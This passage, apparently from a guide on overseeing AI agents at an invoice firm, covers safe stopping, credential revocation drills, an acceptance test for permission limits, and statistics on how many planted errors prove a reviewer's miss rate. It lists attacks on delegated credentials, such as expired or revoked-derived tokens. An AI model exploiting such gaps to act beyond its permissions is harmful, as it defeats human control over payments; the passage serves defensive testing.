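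The payment without a reply is the most awkward case. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore reports a stop as complete, incomplete or indeterminate, and never counts a timeout as success. The firm's stop screen should treat timeouts the same way.

An abrupt stop can itself cause harm. Perez compares agents to a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. At the invoice firm, someone might kill the payer after the bank accepts a payment but before the ledger records it. The invoice would still look unpaid the next morning, and the firm could pay it twice. It is safer to refuse new calls, let the harness record the results of calls already sent, and then end the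 process.

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a "safe state". Perez criticises the Act for not defining this term, so a builder has to define it. For this firm, a safe state could mean that every invoice is either paid and recorded as paid, or unpaid and on a clerk's list. The firm could also use that list to see where to resume.

### An acceptance test

An auditor can test the limits and checks before the system handles real money, using copies of the bank and mail tools when a mistake with the real ones would be costly. The times and numbers below are examples for the invoice firm.

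| Requirement | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker is refused every action outside its table | Send every forbidden call with each worker's own credentials | The software refuses all of them, and all permitted calls still work |
| Nobody can widen a delegated credential | Raise its amount, remove a limit and request a wider replacement | Every attempt fails |
| Every consequential action is in the log with a principal | Compare ten days of logs with the bank statement and mail server | No payment or letter is missing, and each names the clerk |
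| Reviewers catch known errors | Plant 60 errors in the review queue | No misses, and no more than 5% of correct requests refused |
| Revocation takes effect in time | Revoke a working credential 20 times | The tools accept no call after 60 seconds, including calls with derived credentials |
| Stopping the supervisor stops the workers | Kill the supervisor during a run | No worker acts after 60 seconds, and every unfinished invoice is on the clerk's list |

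The permission table covers five agents and six tools, and allows six of the 30 combinations. The auditor tests the other 24, plus the limits on each tool, for example by attempting a payment of £5,001. The auditor should send these calls directly rather than ask the model to make them, because if the model declines to make a forbidden payment, the software that is supposed to refuse it hasn't been tested.

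The attacks in *Delegation Without Trust* make a good checklist for testing credentials. They include using an expired token, using a token derived from a revoked one, passing on a token that belongs to another worker, and sending a limit in a format the software can't read. The software should refuse a request with an unreadable limit, because ignoring the limit would in effect remove it.

In the revocation drill, a test worker makes a harmless call every second, and the auditor records the last call the tool accepts. Some drills should begin while a call is in progress or a message is waiting in a queue. Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately breaking parts of the system, such as by making a worker unavailable or corrupting its output. The auditor could switch off the payment check and confirm that the system holds payments.

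### What 60 planted errors can prove

If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching all n planted ones is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses 4.9% of errors, or about one in 20, still has a 5% chance of catching all 60 errors in a test. A perfect score on 60 errors therefore rules out miss rates above about 5% at 95% confidence. For a perfect score, dividing 3 by the number of errors gives nearly the same limit.

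| Errors planted | Errors missed | Highest miss rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The same arithmetic applies to the drills. After 20 successful revocations, the true share of late ones could still be almost 14%. It doesn't apply to the forbidden calls, because the enforcement point runs fixed rules and should return the same result every time.

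Whether 5% is good enough depends on how many real errors reach the queue. On the earlier assumptions, a monitor on payments and letters sends the clerk about 1.8 real errors a day. At a 5% miss rate, the clerk would miss one about every 11 working days. The 5% limit also applies only to all error types combined. If the 60 errors consist of ten of each of six types, a clerk with a perfect score could still miss up to 26% of any one type.

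The auditor has to count wrong refusals because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The queue software also needs its own list of the planted cases, so it can block the payment if the clerk approves one.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. The person who invents them can include only mistakes they have thought of, and usually changes one figure in otherwise consistent documents. When the reader misread invoice 611, the same wrong amount appeared in every later report and in the ledger, which made it look right. A clerk who knows about a test may also read more carefully. Failure-tracing tools also did far better on injected errors than on real ones.

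Reid and colleagues suggest including near misses and cases from the firm's own history in the test. Someone must first establish the right answer to each historical case, with more time than a clerk normally gets. Adding these cases makes the test more realistic, but it still leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. The auditor should therefore treat the 5% as a limit on the miss rate for errors like the planted ones, and expect the rate for real errors to be higher.

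### When to test again

A passing result applies only to the system the auditor tested. Reid and colleagues note that agents and the links between them may change during deployment, and *Delegation Without Trust* limits its findings to particular versions of each framework.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new function in an existing one | Forbidden calls, the log and revocation |
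| A new permission or a changed limit | Forbidden calls and credentials |
| A new model or new instructions | Planted errors, including mistakes typical of the new model |
| A new worker, or a new link between workers | Everything |
| A new framework version, or a change in how a tool runs | Revocation, stopping the supervisor and the log |
| A new reviewer or a much longer queue | Planted errors |

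Changes to how a tool runs are easy to overlook. A programmer might move the payment tool to a separate thread to make it faster without changing any permissions, but in Khan's tests, whether a tool ran in a separate thread determined whether a cancelled action still took effect.

Outside suppliers can also change a tool or a model without telling the firm, so some tests should run on a schedule. A revocation drill takes minutes and could run every month. The firm can plant errors continuously. The clerk has 58 decisions to make a day and a limit of 60, which leaves room for two planted errors a day, or a new set of 60 every six weeks.
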